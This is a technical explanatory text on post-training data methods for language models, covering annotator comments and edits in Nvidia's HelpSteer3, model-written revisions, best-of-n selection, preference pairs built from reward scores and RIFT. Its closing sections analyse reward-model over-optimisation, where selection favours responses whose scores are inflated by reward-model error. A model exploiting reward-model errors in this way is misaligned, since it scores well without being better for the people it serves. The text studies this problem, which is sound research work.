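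D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta's process was designed more to raise quality than to keep changes minimal. That seems right, since Meta asked annotators to improve the response, and when an annotator rewrites half of it, it is hard to tell which changes made it better, as with a simple choice between two responses. Meta didn't report how much the edits contributed to the finished model.

### Comments and edits in HelpSteer3

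Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project, which also produced HelpSteer3-Preference, gives a much more detailed picture. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe how more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and regions wrote comments on responses and edited them:

1. Nvidia took prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two responses to each, using models of many sizes.
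2. Three to five annotators commented on each response in 2 to 10 sentences. Each comment opened with a fixed verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could review both responses before finalising their comments, which discouraged harsh criticism of minor faults.
3. Nvidia kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most.
4. Separate people edited the response to address the comments, and summarised what they had changed.
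5. A Llama model checked each comment against that summary. Nvidia removed comments that the edit had apparently ignored, which left an average of 2.3 per edit.

| Dataset | Responses | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 81,642 | Responses with written comments, averaging 438 characters each |
| Edits | 14,461 | Responses with comments and an edited version |
| Good and bad edits | 3,274 | Responses with one edit that followed the comments and one that didn't |

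Fewer than one in five of the responses with comments also have an edit, partly because Nvidia never sent editors the responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful. The perfectly helpful responses had nothing to fix, and the unhelpful ones needed rewriting from scratch.

This saves money, but the edits then come only from the middle of the quality range, so a model trained on them sees no responses that an editor should leave alone or throw away. The rule can also hide errors. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers often miss factual mistakes in confident writing. A fluent but wrong response may therefore be rated "perfectly helpful" three times and never reach an editor. The corrections would then miss the same errors that ordinary choices fail to penalise.

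### Editors who ignored the comments, and a model that copied

Early in the project, many editors changed what they thought needed changing instead of what the comments asked for. Nvidia's researchers looked at a sample of these disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to incentives, because a commenter can raise a serious problem with little effort, but an editor who accepts the criticism has to do the rewriting. Deleting text is also easier than writing it, and the bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by about 33.

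"Bad" here means that the editor strayed from the comments, which doesn't always make the response worse. In one example, the prompt was just "Tourism marriage", and the response explained destination weddings in eight numbered points. A commenter called the point about "unique experiences" generic. The good edit only deleted that point. The bad edit also deleted a point about the local economy and added a paragraph explaining that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. Some readers would probably prefer the bad edit. The 3,274 pairs are therefore better evidence about following instructions than about quality in general.

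Nvidia had the bad edits redone and kept both versions as preference pairs, which helped fix a different problem. A model trained by SFT on the edits returned the original response unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the comments described clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that SFT's way of counting errors caused this. Human editors keep most of a response, so if an edit changes 15 tokens out of 300, a model that copies the original gets about 95% of the tokens right.

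Nvidia dealt with this by building pairs in which the chosen response was a good edit and the rejected response was either a bad edit or an unchanged copy. It trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for RL, after which the copying stopped. But sometimes the best response is an unchanged copy, which is never the chosen response in these pairs.

### What the trained models achieved in March 2025

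Nvidia used the data to train two models that work alongside a chatbot. The chatbot drafts a response, a feedback model writes comments on it, and an edit model revises the draft. Most of the tests used Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. An LLM judge compares each response with one from an older model.

One round of comments and editing raised the score of Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter chat model from 85.0 to 87.0. Scaling up the process to eight drafts per prompt, with many more comments and a separate model to pick the final response, raised the score to 92.7. On 5 March 2025, this was higher than the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview (90.4) and DeepSeek's R1 (92.3), although the lead over R1 was within the margin of error. These systems are now old, and the comparison with simple best-of-n selection is more informative. With a similar amount of generated text and the same reward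 model making the final pick, choosing the best of 16 drafts scored 88.5, while commenting and editing scored 91.0.

The written comments seem to matter mainly on hard prompts. Nvidia trained a second edit model on the same edits without the comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, slightly below the unedited drafts, while a comparable model given the comments scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The Arena Hard gap is close to the measurement error, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

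Nvidia also ran a small test with human judges, who preferred the edited response on 16 of 44 usable prompts and the original on 7, and found no real difference on 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

The edited responses can also be used as instruction data. Nvidia trained the 70-billion-parameter chat model on its own drafts after they had gone through the full process of commenting, editing and selection. The trained model scored 88.4 on Arena Hard without running the other two models. This recovers a fair part of the gain with much less compute at run time, but the reward model's selection contributed to it as well as the edits.

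### From human comments to model-written revisions

The idea of turning comments into training data predates HelpSteer3. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person writes feedback on a model's output and a language model uses it to generate several improved versions. The developer keeps the version most similar to the feedback and fine-tunes a model on the results. With 100 pieces of feedback, the method produced a model whose summaries human evaluators preferred to human-written ones about 51% of the time. Human-written summaries are a weak baseline, since OpenAI's labellers had once preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, but writing 100 comments takes very little labour.

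Other developers automated the corrections and criticism. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic gave a language model a list of written principles, the "constitution", and prompted it to revise responses to make them safer. Criticism can take even less work to produce when a task has a known answer. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason, includes one kind of feedback that automatically notes that a solution is wrong and then gives the right answer.

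D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested whether revising a response makes better preference pairs than choosing between two, using models instead of human annotators. They sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had the stronger GPT-4 Turbo revise each one with as few changes as possible, and marked the revision as preferred over the original. They also built two comparison datasets, one in which GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's responses and one in which it wrote a new response without seeing Llama's. All three datasets used the same 32,000 prompts.

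They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with a new objective called APO-zero:

loss = −σ( r(chosen) ) + σ( r(rejected) )

where r is β times the log of a response's new probability over its starting one. DPO depends only on the gap between the two values of r, so the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. The table gives the largest gain during training, in percentage points, on a test of difficult questions with known answers.

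| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's response | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's responses | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new response | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Revisions clearly beat choices with APO-zero but clearly lost to them with DPO, the standard method. The poor results in the bottom row suggest that a stronger writer isn't enough, and that it helps if the chosen response resembles the rejected one. However, each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates all of them. With a newer set of questions, revisions' lead over choices under APO-zero shrank to 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval, the best model trained on choices beat the best one trained on revisions.

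The revisions also weren't very minimal. On average, a revision and its original shared 43% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39% for two separate responses from Llama. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a miscount of Parisian restaurants in a table, then added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on that pair learns to count a little better and perhaps also to add similar praise.

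At least one developer has used this method. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a dataset of about 700,000 conversations in which a jury of LLM judges picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. For instruction-following data, the developers then revised the chosen response. They seem to have paired the revision with a different response rather than with its own earlier draft, which would improve the quality of the pair but lose most of the close contrast between a draft and its revision.

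### Tests of edits and comments against plain choices

The most direct recent test is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in a response and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each step became a preference pair. A response with four disliked passages thus gives four pairs, each with a single fix, whereas an ordinary edit would combine all four fixes in one pair. The method outperformed standard choices between two responses and pairs built from complete rewrites.

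Developers also have to decide whether to train the model to imitate the edited response through SFT, or to pair it with the original and use DPO. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that the better choice depends on how thorough the editors are. Let γ be the smallest chance that an edit turns a response into the ideal one. Under their assumptions, editing leaves at most a share 1 − γ of the original distance between the model's responses and the ideal. If γ is 0.8, no more than 20% of the distance remains, but if γ is 0.1, up to 90% may remain. SFT on partly corrected responses teaches the model to write partly corrected responses, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, whereas DPO only requires the edited response to be better than the original.

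They tested this with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format, and edited responses to satisfy either all of them or only some. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit the trained models' responses, relative to response length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
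|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited response | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edited and original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With partial edits, DPO beat imitation on both tasks, as the theory predicts. With thorough edits, each method did better on one task. Combining them worked far better than either alone for summaries, but not for emails. Meta similarly added a small imitation term to DPO when training Llama 3. The DPO models in this experiment tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the output. Some of DPO's bad results may therefore reflect unstable training. The experiment also involved no real users and no comparison with plain choices.

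The best test of what comments add reuses HelpSteer3. In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia had a language model break each comment into yes-or-no points, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "includes inline comments: no", and kept a point only if the other annotators had made a similar one. Nvidia then trained a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given point, and compared it with one trained on annotators' choices between the same responses.

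On two tests for reward models, the model trained on comments scored higher than the one trained on choices, with 83.6 against 78.5 on RM-Bench and 76.3 against 68.9 on JudgeBench. It did slightly worse on maths and on the comparisons that RM-Bench classes as easy. The comparison between the models wasn't quite even, because the researchers specified which quality the comment-trained model should assess in each category. When they specified "accuracy of information" every time, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. Comments still helped, but most of the advantage on JudgeBench came from specifying the right quality. In practice, a developer may well know which quality to specify, and a reward model trained only on choices can't use that information.

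### Is the extra labour worth it?

The average HelpSteer3 comment is about 440 characters long, while the responses that went on to editing averaged about 1,640. Annotators therefore wrote roughly a quarter as much as they read, where a plain choice would have needed one click. Much of that writing went unused, because the filters kept only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million yes-or-no points extracted from it. Some of the discarded points were surely correct, since Nvidia chose to lose good points rather than keep bad ones.

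This expense is hard to justify for every pair. Corrections are most valuable when a response is nearly right, with a local fault such as a wrong number or a bug in code, and the editor has the expertise to spot it. If a response is bad throughout, the editor has to replace it, which produces an expensive demonstration that differs too much from the original to form a close contrast. Comments make more sense when a developer wants to know what annotators are rewarding, or when a model can use the comment to revise the response.

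Developers get some edits for free from people who use writing assistants and coding tools. These users correct the output because they need it to be right, so they have a better reason to be careful than most paid annotators. However, the framework of Misra and colleagues treats a response that the user leaves alone as having no faults, when the user may have missed a false sentence. Developers who rely on these edits should have experts check a sample of the untouched responses.

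## How are high-scoring outputs selected and turned into training data?

Editing improves responses one at a time, and somebody has to do the editing. Best-of-n selection needs people only indirectly, because their choices trained the reward model. The developer samples many responses and throws most of them away. Lambert, who uses the common name "rejection sampling", describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Few developers publish their settings, but the basic procedure is simple:

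1. Choose the prompts. The easiest option is to reuse the prompts from the first round of SFT, though this can cause some overfitting.
2. Sample n responses to each prompt from the current model. Successful projects have used 10 to 30 or more. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, usually lies between 0.7 and 1.0. At a temperature of 0, all n responses would be practically identical.
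3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and discard the others.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, with the same loss as in ordinary SFT.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model, if another round seems worthwhile.

A chatbot can also run steps 2 to 4 each time a user asks a question and show only the highest-scoring response, but this requires generating n responses per question. Fine-tuning provides some of the same benefit while generating only one.

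As an easy check on the whole procedure, Lambert suggests training a second model on responses picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on high-scoring responses does no better than this one, the reward model isn't contributing anything, and any improvement over the starting model must come from something else.

### Rejection sampling in statistics

Best-of-n selection is also called "rejection sampling", a name from statistics, where it means something different. A statistician who can't sample directly from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and accepts each draw with a probability that depends on how common it should be in the complicated one. The accepted draws then follow the complicated distribution exactly. Best-of-n selection keeps exactly one of every n responses, however good or bad they all are, and involves no random acceptance.

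Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, applied the statistical version to language models and called their method RSO. The distribution they want is the one from the DPO derivation, in which each response has its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). To get it, they sample from the starting model and accept a response with probability

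P(accept) = e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r is the response's score and r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. In the boiled-egg example, the reward model gave the long, partly false response B a score of 2.6, the correct response A 1.8, "A week." 0.4 and the wrong answer −1.2. With β set to 1, B is certain to pass, while A has a 45% chance, "A week." 11% and the wrong answer 2%. As β shrinks towards zero, only B survives, which is best-of-n selection. As β grows, everything passes and the data are just ordinary samples.

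A higher β means the developer trusts the reward model less, and best-of-n selection amounts to trusting it completely. Some distrust was reasonable for the reward model that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used, which agreed with human labels on only about 73% of summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, used the acceptance rule to narrow these to eight, had the reward model label pairs of the eight, and trained on those pairs. Human raters preferred the resulting models to ones trained by DPO directly on the original human-labeled pairs. Best-of-n is still more common, perhaps because it has no β to tune.

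### Which responses to keep

Instead of step 4, a developer can keep every response above a fixed score, or pool the responses to all prompts and keep the highest-scoring share. The table uses an example from Lambert with five prompts and four responses to each, and adds a threshold of 0.6.

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | At least 0.6 | Top five of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
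| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The top five responses in the pool have a slightly higher average score than the best response to each prompt (0.78 against 0.76), but they include two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. The threshold keeps eight responses with an average score of 0.71, and the developer can't know in advance how many it will keep.

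Pooling and thresholds both compare scores across prompts, which reward models don't learn to do. The low scores for prompt 5 may mean that the responses are bad or that the reward model gives low scores to everything on that subject. Subtracting each prompt's average score would correct for the subject, but then four terrible responses would look the same as four excellent ones.

A threshold makes more sense when the score has a fixed meaning, like the 7 out of 7 that OpenAI's labellers gave under FeedME, or a correct final answer in maths. With an ordinary reward model, selecting the best response to each prompt is the safer default, though this keeps one even when every response is poor.

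### What a larger n buys

Suppose the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The table shows what happens as n grows.

| n | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best response outscores a fresh sample | Upper limit on the distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
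| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

If scores are normally distributed, going from one sample to four raises the expected best score by 1.03 standard deviations. Going from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.57. Each further gain takes many more samples because very high scores are rare, and even with 1,000 samples the expected best is only about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

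The third column comes from comparing the best of n responses with one fresh response. If no responses tie, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the original n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound, since ties lower the probability.

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how much selection changes the model's behaviour. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, then averaging over the responses that the new procedure produces. It is zero if nothing has changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if all these responses have become twice as likely.

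For best-of-n selection, rank all possible responses from u = 0 (the worst) to u = 1 (the best). Selection multiplies the probability of a response at position u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, and one in the middle half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, gives only an upper limit. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the reward model prefers one of them. However large n is, the preferred answer can at most double in probability, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula gives 3.17 for n = 64. The formula is close to exact when the model almost never writes the same response twice, which is normal for long answers but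 not for one-word ones.

The distance matters because the reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and because a model that moves far from its starting point can lose other abilities. The distance also grows faster than the score as n increases. Between n = 1 and n = 4, each additional standard deviation of score adds about 0.6 units of distance, compared with about 2.3 between n = 16 and n = 64.

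The gains in the table are in score. Quality rises by less, because the reward model is especially likely to have overrated the response it scored highest (the winner's curse). The gains are also relative to how much the scores vary, so if a model writes practically the same answer 64 times, the best is hardly better than the average.

### Repeating the procedure

Several small rounds can require fewer samples than one large one. Suppose fine-tuning worked perfectly, so that after one round with n = 4, every response from the new model was as good as the best of four from the original model. The best of four from the new model would then be as good as the best of 16 from the original, and a third round would match the best of 64 with a total of 12 samples per prompt instead of 64.

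Fine-tuning is imperfect in practice, but the direction seems right. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found it far more sample-efficient to draw new responses from the current model in each round than to keep drawing from the starting one. As their 3-billion-parameter model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then declined. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training was one of the simplest remedies they compared, and it gave the best overall compromise between raising reward and preserving these abilities.

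Two early methods helped make this loop standard. *RAFT* (2023) repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best responses. Unlike PPO, it keeps generation separate from training, which takes less memory and lets developers read the selected data before training on it. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), from the same year, has two steps, as *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) explains. In the Grow step, the model writes a large set of responses, and developers can then repeat the Improve step several times on that set. Reusing responses means generating fewer, but later Improve steps train on the output of an outdated model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST for maths and programming, where answers are scored only as right or wrong.

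A right-or-wrong score gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound method. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains models to decide when to search for information and when to answer directly, changes the selection step to address this. Suppose one of eight attempts to answer from memory succeeds, while six of eight attempts that search first succeed. Ordinary selection would keep all seven correct attempts, including the lucky guess. The modified method first identifies which sequence of actions reliably succeeds, here searching and then answering, then picks the best attempt that followed it.

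### How Meta selected data for Llama 2

Llama 2 is a large-scale example of repeated selection. Touvron and colleagues describe five successive versions of the chat model. For each new version, Meta sampled a set of responses to every prompt from the most recent chat model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from its latest models, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of responses absent from its training data.

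Meta used this process only with the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller models on its highest-scoring responses. Meta did not have to repeat the sampling for every size, and the smaller models could learn from answers they would rarely have written themselves. However, the data were no longer on-policy for the smaller models, and Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this for future work.

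To train each version of Llama 2-Chat up to the third, Meta used only responses from the previous version. It then began to include the best responses from all earlier versions, partly because the third version had become worse at writing rhymes. Touvron and colleagues report a considerable improvement but give no figures.

Meta used only selection until the fourth version, then added PPO, which it ran on the model that selection had produced. Selection compares many responses to the same prompt, all from one fixed model, while PPO generates one response per prompt and updates the model continually. Because Meta repeated the selection, the difference between the two methods was smaller.

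Meta also plotted the highest and median rewards among up to 100 samples. As the number of samples grew, the maximum kept rising while the median stayed level. The gap between them is roughly what fine-tuning on the best response could gain. The best sampling temperature changed as training progressed. For a chat model already trained with RL or selection, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling between 10 and 100 responses, which is above the usual range. Such training probably makes a model's responses more alike, so finding an unusually good one takes more randomness.

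On Meta's own helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with the annotators only 63.2% of the time. Agreement was 80.7% for pairs in which they had called one response "significantly better", but 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A reward model like this can keep clearly bad responses out of the dataset, but its choice among the best few of 64 may be little better than chance. This is another reason to expect small gains from a very large n.

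Human raters preferred the finished 70-billion-parameter model's responses in 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, preferred ChatGPT's in about 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties. But Meta changed the reward model, the human data and sometimes the training method between versions, so these results are evidence for the whole process rather than for selection alone.

### Preference pairs made from scores

Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring response leaves the other n − 1 unused. Developers can pair one of them, as the rejected response, with the highest-scoring one to form a preference pair. The lowest-scoring response is the obvious choice, because the reward model is less likely to have ranked two responses in the wrong order when their scores are far apart.

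In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on reward models instead of chat models. They trained a base preference model on half of a dataset of human preferences between summaries, then sampled 64 new summaries for each of the remaining prompts. They used a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst of each 64, and trained a new reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and the human-labeled ones.

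The table compares this method with two simpler ways of making pairs. The last column shows how often each reward model's pick from 64 summaries beat a single ordinary summary, according to a separate judge trained on held-out human choices.

| Training data | Accuracy on human test pairs | Win rate of best-of-64 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Human pairs, plus two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
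| Human pairs, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Human pairs, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on random pairs of responses labelled by the base model slightly hurt performance, because the base model misjudged many pairs that were close in quality and the new model learned those errors. Pairing the best response with the worst improved both measures.

The two measures don't always move together. With best-against-random pairs, accuracy fell by 1.4 points while the picks got better. When Pace and colleagues repeated the best-against-worst procedure for several rounds, the gain in accuracy shrank but the picks kept improving. This is probably because the human test pairs came from other models, whereas best-of-n selection depends on ranking this model's own responses, mainly the good ones. A developer who compares reward models only by their accuracy on old human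 pairs may therefore choose the wrong one for selection.

Pace and colleagues also show that if the base model's estimated preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, a best-against-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as n grows, or at least 80% when ε = 0.1. But the condition has to hold for every possible pair, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to turn up responses for which it fails. The researchers were aware of this risk and saw no sign of it up to n = 64.

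The lowest-scoring response is a poor choice for the rejected response when training a chat model with DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Raising the number of samples per prompt from five to 200 didn't consistently improve the models, and some got worse.

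The researchers then sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These allow 21 pairings, and the researchers trained each of the four models on each pairing, for 84 trained models. The best results usually came from a chosen response at or near the top and a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing two standard deviations above the mean with two below won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%.

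The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses should be wide, but not as wide as possible. Xiao and colleagues found that training on best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest loss of the pairings they tracked, and they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses probably has an obvious flaw, and a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about what makes an ordinary answer mediocre.

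The rejected response may not need to score exactly two standard deviations below the mean. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend approximating that point by rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples. In a normal distribution, though, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Either real scores have a longer lower tail, or a fairly broad range of rejected responses works.

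The gain from extra samples is also modest. With 400 samples per prompt, the recommended method scored 49.1% on the same benchmark, while pairing best against worst scored 42.0%. But an earlier team had reported 48.2% for best against worst with only five samples, and on a benchmark of 805 questions, a difference of one point could easily be chance. The two methods are identical at five samples, so using only five loses little.

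Some developers now make wide-gap pairs without scoring any responses. According to Lambert, the teams behind the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The rationale is that the difference between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. This method takes much less compute than sampling hundreds of responses, but it relies on the larger model's answer always being better.

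### Learning from low-scoring responses

Preference pairs still leave most of the samples unused. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a way to train on all of them, giving each response a positive or negative weight r according to its score. Simply multiplying the usual SFT loss by this weight makes training collapse. The loss becomes −r log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the response. For a good response, this is ordinary SFT. For a bad one, the loss falls as the response becomes less likely, as intended, but it has no lower limit and its slope grows as p shrinks. With r = −0.2, the slope is 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 20 when p is 0.01, so training pushes hardest against responses that the model has already almost stopped giving.

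RIFT keeps the logarithm for good responses and drops it for bad ones:

loss = −r log p if r > 0, and −r p if r < 0

The second expression can't fall below zero, and its slope stays at 0.2 in the example. But a complete long response has a tiny probability, so the second expression would barely affect the model's parameters. The idea therefore makes most sense applied to one token at a time.

Most of the tests were in maths. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems. Correct solutions got a weight of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. About a third of the smallest model's 24,000 solutions were wrong, and ordinary selection would have discarded them. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

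| Model | Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

RIFT scored higher each time, but its 11.4-point lead with the smallest model is probably not typical. With a different set of training problems, fine-tuning the same model on correct solutions alone reached 35.9%, and RIFT led by only 1.8 points. Liu, Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate five times lower for RIFT than for correct-only training, so part of the advantage may come from smaller updates.

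The paper reports a 19.1-point lead for RIFT with the smallest model when a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. This result is best ignored, because the correct-only figures in that comparison exactly match the ones for Qwen3-1.7B under the other measure, which is almost certainly a copying error.

A wrong maths answer clearly deserves a negative weight, but reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a developer using RIFT with an ordinary reward model has to decide which scores count as bad. The cutoff could be each prompt's average score, for example. In the maths tests, rescaling weights around each problem's average gave 36.6%, slightly worse than the 37.5% with fixed weights.

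Liu, Liu and colleagues also tried RIFT on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33.2% on three benchmarks after RIFT and 31.4% after DPO. RIFT took about half the memory to train because it doesn't need a copy of the starting model. They attributed the smaller gain to noisier labels. They didn't compare RIFT with best-of-n selection on this dataset, so it remains unclear whether the responses that best-of-n discards are worth keeping when the scores come from a reward model.

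## What happens when the reward model is wrong about the responses it picks?

Best-of-n selection tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates, because each extra sample is another chance for a large error in a response's favour. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

### The winner's curse in numbers

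Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 16 responses has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50.

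Quality and error have the same distribution and affect the score in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.25, compared with 0 for a response picked at random, and the other half of the apparent gain is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors of any size:

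expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The table applies it to reward models with smaller and larger errors, while quality keeps a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Random pairs ranked correctly | Winner's score, n = 16 | Winner's quality, n = 16 | Winner's quality, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 2.10 |
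| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

The worst reward model gives its winning responses the highest scores, so a high average score in the selected data doesn't show that the data are good. But raising n from 16 to 64 increases true quality by about a third in every row. If all errors were like this, a larger n would never lower true quality, even with a poor reward model.

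### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether strong selection works depends on the tails of the reward model's error. Very large errors are extremely rare when the distribution has light tails, as the normal distribution does, and much more common when it has heavy tails.

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and the score is 10. If quality and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. If quality is still normal but large errors become rarer only with the cube of their size, an error of 10 is an eighth as likely as an error of 5. A quality of 0, which is average, with an error of 10 is then about 34,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 with an error of 5. In that case, the score of 10 is almost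 certainly a mistake and gives practically no information about quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for a developer who keeps every response that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the kept responses rises without limit if the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit. But if the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, it eventually falls back to that of an unselected response. A larger n acts like a higher threshold because it raises the winning score. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

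To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores, but found only modest increases, in sequences that the chat model would almost never write. This is fairly reassuring for a developer who samples 16 responses per prompt. But a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million responses. The proofs also assume that the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true of real reward models.

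### Experiments on over-optimisation

Measuring the true quality of thousands of selected responses would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with a smaller model and scored those responses with the gold model.

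The gold score first rose with n and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and it held.

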